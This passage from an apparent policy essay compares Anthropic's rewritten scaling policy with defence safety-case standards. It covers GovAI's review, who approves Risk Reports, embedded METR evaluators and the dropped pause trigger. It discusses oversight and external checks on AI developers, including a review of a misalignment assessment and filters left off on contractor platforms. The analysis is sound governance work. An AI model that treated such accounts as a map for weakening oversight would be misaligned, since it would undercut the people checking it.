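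| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises applies when several companies are racing closely and at least one has poor safeguards, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. It also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

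#### GovAI's assessment

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, at first disliked the new policy but later viewed it more favourably. They say Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if competitors did not follow, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft by a state has moved from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

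Williams and Freund are concerned about more than the lost promise to pause. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and some may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without adopting the new reports. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe that the old promise was binding. Williams and Freund also think that a company that blames competition should campaign harder for regulation, since only a rule that applies to every company would solve that problem.

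In the policy's favour, they find that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They particularly value the reports on models used only internally, because a model can be dangerous before its release and no other developer published such assessments in a structured way. The roadmap's goals are also nearer and more concrete than the undefined ASL-4 standards were. Their overall verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

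### Who judges the argument?

The ministry and Anthropic both replaced fixed requirements with arguments but kept some levels for cases they already understood. They differ most in who decides whether an argument is good enough.

| | Defence Standard 00-56 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the change | Flexibility, and confusion with the levels in other standards | Rigid lists, and competitors that might not follow |
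| Author of the argument | Usually the supplier | Anthropic |
| Judge | The ministry, as customer | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Outside check | An independent auditor acting for the ministry | Invited reviewers, compulsory only in some cases |
| Legal duty behind it | Risks must be ALARP | None in the policy itself |

Defence suppliers also compete, and a careful one might lose a contract to a cheaper rival. But the ministry can impose the same requirements on every bidder, so no supplier has to weaken its safety work for fear that others will. AI developers have no customer that can do this, though Anthropic would ideally like third parties to take on that role.

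Until then, Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the company relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to a danger that competitors already pose. At least 200 employees see the full report. Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy, but the review covers procedures, not outcomes. Haddon-Cave criticised the same limitation in audits of safety cases.

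The Nimrod case shows that a separate customer can also accept a poor safety argument. Still, the ministry can refuse a supplier's system and lose only that system, whereas Anthropic's executives would have to reject their own company's product.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only for heavily redacted Risk Reports on highly capable models. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive an almost complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review.

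The November declaration about automated research does not clearly activate this rule, because it concerned the company's overall progress and not a particular model.

By then, Anthropic had gone beyond its policy. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, it announced that six people from METR would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. This is a real improvement, because Anthropic could have blocked publication of the August review of its misalignment assessment. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

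OpenAI's four groups of embedded assessors each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators inside a company can notice things that its written argument omits. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's February Risk Report, for example, would have had no reason to suspect that the biological weapons filters were off on the contractor platforms. Someone with access to the company's systems could have checked, though they might not have looked in the right place.

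The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can impose penalties, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and its staff can publish an unfavourable report but cannot stop a model from being trained or released. The ministry's independent auditors have no such power either, but they report to a customer that has it.

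### Without a preset trigger

A fixed trigger makes a broken promise easy to recognise. Under Anthropic's old policy, releasing a model above the weapons threshold without ASL-3 safeguards would have been a clear breach. If the company now justifies releasing a more advanced model with a poor argument, critics first have to show that the argument is poor, possibly without seeing the redacted evidence.

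Outsiders also learn more from a pause when a trigger requires it. GovAI thinks a pause under the old policy would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments or other companies to act. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway would attract less attention.

All this assumes the company would have kept its promise, which Williams and Freund doubted even before the rewrite. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception for competitors, or dropped it openly. The second option would have rewarded the company for claiming its models added little risk. They prefer the third, which they consider more honest.

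Anthropic could have kept some triggers when it dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund suggest that it could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before deploying any model above a set capability. Such promises would burden the company much less than a pause, so it would have less reason to avoid them, and outsiders could check whether it had kept them. The ministry made a similar fix when it reissued 00-55, which restored definite objectives for software but let suppliers choose how to meet them.

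Anthropic's delay in November 2026 shows that a company can slow down without a preset trigger. But the policy sets no conditions for ending the delay, so Anthropic will decide for itself whether its safety work is good enough to end it.
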